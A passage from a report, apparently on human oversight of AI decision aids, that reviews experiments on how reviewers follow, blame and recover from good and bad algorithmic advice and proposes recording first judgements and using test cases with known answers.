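The first change had no clear effect. Franchise managers' rate of following the system rose by about 1 percentage point relative to managers of Zara's own shops (95% interval −3 to 5). After the second change, the relative increase was about 9.5 points (roughly 6 to 13), which closed about two-thirds of the original gap between the two groups.

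A manager who learns that revenue is 55% may not know whether that is good, but will see a problem if it was 62% a year ago. Tse and colleagues' students likewise needed to know their own errors before they could make much use of an algorithm's stated error. Zara, however, compared managers' results with their own past results. The system forecast revenue for both its price and the manager's, but managers never learned what the system's price would actually have earned. The second change seems to have worked by shifting their attention from stock to revenue, since it gave them no evidence that the system was better than they were.

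Zara made both changes everywhere at once, so anything else that affected only the franchises in 2012 could also explain the increase. The managers of Zara's own shops were also an imperfect comparison group, because they had helped to improve the screens. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca report that use rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the system least, and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed it most. Some of this change is probably chance, since people with unusually low or high figures tend to be closer to average the next time. The researchers also point out that a manager who adopts a recommended price may already have had that price in mind.

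### Working out which advice was bad

After a bad result, a reviewer has to work out what caused it, and this is harder if several systems gave advice. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval game. Their 26 participants each played six games of up to seven minutes. Every minute, they chose how many of their five aircraft would defend their own carrier and how many would attack the enemy's. One AI advised them on defence and another on attack. Players could see the score but not which decisions had produced it.

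According to Parakh and Feigh, the results depended mainly on when players sent their defenders. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence AI advised sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. After bad games, many players left their defence as it was and delayed their attacks instead. The researchers conclude that these players mistakenly blamed the timing of their attacks, and so corrected for the wrong adviser.

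The statistical evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A suitable test would compare how often players changed the timing of their attacks after good games and after bad ones. The published coefficients and standard errors imply that the main test instead compared how often games with early and late attacks ended badly. Among 27 games after which players kept the same defence, 11 of the 15 with early attacks had ended badly, compared with two of the 12 with late attacks. These counts reproduce the published test result (χ² = 9.18). If anything, they suggest that attack timing mattered, so delaying the attack after a loss may have been sensible.

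The experiment also had no group that received quicker or more detailed feedback, so it can't show that delay caused any confusion. Reviewers could still plausibly face this problem. If one system scores CVs, another scores video interviews, and the new employee leaves after three months, the recruiter has little evidence about which score to distrust.

### When an aid suddenly gets worse

An aid's quality can fall without warning, for example after a software update. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 100 people chose chess moves over 30 trials with advice from an AI. For some participants, the quality of the advice fell from 80% to 20% after trial 20.

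| Trials | Quality of advice | Good final moves |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 80% | 70% |
| 21–25 | 20% | 21% |
| 26–30 | 20% | 33% |

The moves people chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable decline in quality, so the advice caused the decline. In the first five trials after the change, people did about as badly as if they had accepted every suggestion. They then began to adjust, but only 8% of those who had played well enough earlier for a fair comparison got back to at least 90% of their previous level.

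Liu summarises such a fall by dividing performance in each later period by the earlier level and averaging the results:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.208}{0.696} + \frac{0.328}{0.696}\right) = 0.385$$

Over the last ten trials, people's performance fell to less than two-fifths of its earlier level. In Strickland and colleagues' study, students classifying ships were also slow to adjust to changes in the aid's accuracy, even though they learned after every ship whether the aid had been right. A recruiter who waits a year for results could not notice a similar fall in accuracy from the results alone until a year of bad recommendations had gone through.

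Teaching reviewers to be sceptical would help only when the advice is bad. Liu also reanalysed two experiments in which people answered a question, saw an AI's advice and answered again. The AI was wrong in five of the 24 cases.

| | Art (244 non-experts) | Dermatology (223 professionals) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing wrong advice | 51% | 51% |
| Right after seeing wrong advice | 34% | 44% |
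| Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | 67% | 85% |
| Corrected a wrong answer after right advice | 31% | 10% |

The dermatology professionals, who had 15.5 years of experience on average, resisted more of the bad advice but also made little use of the good advice. The tasks differed too much to tell whether experience was the reason. Within the art experiment, though, people who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (ρ = −.42). These participants seem to have differed mainly in how willing they were to take advice, whether right or wrong.

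The tutorial in *Knowing About Knowing* helped people estimate their own scores more accurately, but Liu finds no clear evidence that it helped them solve puzzles when the advice was wrong. Their accuracy on those puzzles changed by −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9 to 6).

### More agreement without more detection

An organisation might try to help reviewers by showing them more of the system's reasoning. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that used both photographs and technical specifications. Some saw only the overall verdict. Others also saw explanations, or separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, or both. The table compares the simplest display with the fullest, as shares of all recommendations:

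| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 64.9% | 74.1% |
| Sound but overturned | 24.2% | 17.0% |
| Bad but accepted | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Bad and overturned | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| Correct final decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People with the fuller display caught 35% of the bad recommendations, compared with 44% for people with the simplest one. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the fuller display made people better at spotting errors. A manager who saw only the acceptance rate, or only the share of correct decisions, would still think it had improved oversight. Both groups would have made more correct decisions by approving every recommendation, since the AI was right 75% of the time.

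Whether the fuller display is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For every 1,000 recommendations, people using it overturned 72 fewer sound ones and accepted 20 more bad ones. If accepting a bad recommendation does more than 3.6 times as much harm as overturning a sound one (72/20), the fuller display increased total harm even though accuracy rose.

Showing the separate verdicts made people follow the AI more when the photographs and specifications agreed, and made no difference when they conflicted, so the agreement seems to have persuaded people. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate in both cases, which participants could not have known. In another system, agreement between two sources might indicate that a recommendation is more likely to be right. An organisation should check whether it does before showing it to reviewers, though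 this advice is an inference from one experiment.

### What to record

Like many of the experimenters, organisations can ask reviewers for a first judgement before showing them the recommendation, at least for a random sample of cases. They should record this first judgement with the recommendation, the final decision and any later result, and keep recommendations from different systems separate.

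Another experiment in Liu's reanalysis shows why the first judgement matters. In it, 258 people planned trips in six versions of a task. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct final answers ranged from 21% to 72% across the versions. People's first answers had varied in much the same way, and the wrong advice lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on average. Without the first answers, bad advice would have seemed to do far more damage in some versions than in others.

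First judgements are therefore well tested as a research tool. The idea that recording them would improve oversight at work is an inference, and asking reviewers for a first judgement may itself change how they use the advice. If results take a year to arrive, organisations would also have to keep these records for longer than the Act's six-month minimum, provided data protection law allows it.

### When to show totals

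The strongest evidence for showing people both their own total and the aid's comes from Davis and Kottemann's production task. The Zara study adds weaker evidence, from a workplace, that people who see a figure for their own performance need something to compare it with.

How long to wait before reporting a total has to be inferred. In the honours task, a total would need to cover about 20 overrides before the rule was reliably ahead. A reviewer who overrides a similar aid twice a month would take ten months to make that many, plus the time it takes for the results to come in. Until then, the organisation could combine the results of several reviewers.

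Totals are fair only if the organisation can find out who was right whatever the reviewer decided. A fraud team often can, because it can investigate both the payments it blocked and those it allowed. An employer can't find out how the applicants it rejected would have performed, so reviewers could draw the false lessons in the example above from a total based only on the people it hired.

### Using test cases with known answers

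An organisation can give reviewers feedback without waiting for results by adding test cases with known answers to their normal work. It can pair some of these cases with sound recommendations and others with bad ones, then reveal the answers afterwards. Revealing the answers matters because, in the chatbot experiments, people who never saw them did not learn whether to rely on the model.

Liu proposes a similar stress test, in which researchers measure people's performance, give them advice of a known lower quality, and measure how much their performance drops and recovers. Researchers also measure performance with good advice, so that people can't score well by rejecting all advice. So far Liu has only applied these measures to existing data. The idea of using such tests to train or check reviewers at work is this report's inference.

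Deliberate errors are a more reliable way to test reviewers than past cases, because an employer knows how past applicants turned out only if it hired them. For example, the employer could swap two applicants' test scores before the system ranks them and see whether the reviewer notices that the ranking doesn't fit the files. Catching faulty data is a more realistic goal for reviewers than predicting which well-qualified applicant will disappoint.

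Testing a reviewer on 20 bad recommendations gives only a rough estimate of the share they catch, just as 20 results give only a rough estimate of an aid's accuracy. If only 5% of the test recommendations are bad, which might be realistic, a reviewer has to check 400 to see 20 bad ones. If half are bad, 40 are enough, but reviewers might come to expect errors far more often than they really occur.

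The organisation can also test the system after every update on a fixed set of cases with known answers. This would catch a sudden fall in quality without relying on reviewers to notice it, provided the set includes the kind of case affected.

### Why a high acceptance rate isn't enough

People who use an aid equally often can differ widely in accuracy, as the possible policies for the moving-dots task showed. An organisation that looks only at the acceptance rate therefore can't tell good reviewers from bad ones. It needs separate figures for the share of sound recommendations that reviewers accept and the share of bad ones that they catch.

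When accepting every recommendation is the best policy, as in the honours task, the reviewer does not protect against the aid's errors, so the organisation has to find them by testing the aid.
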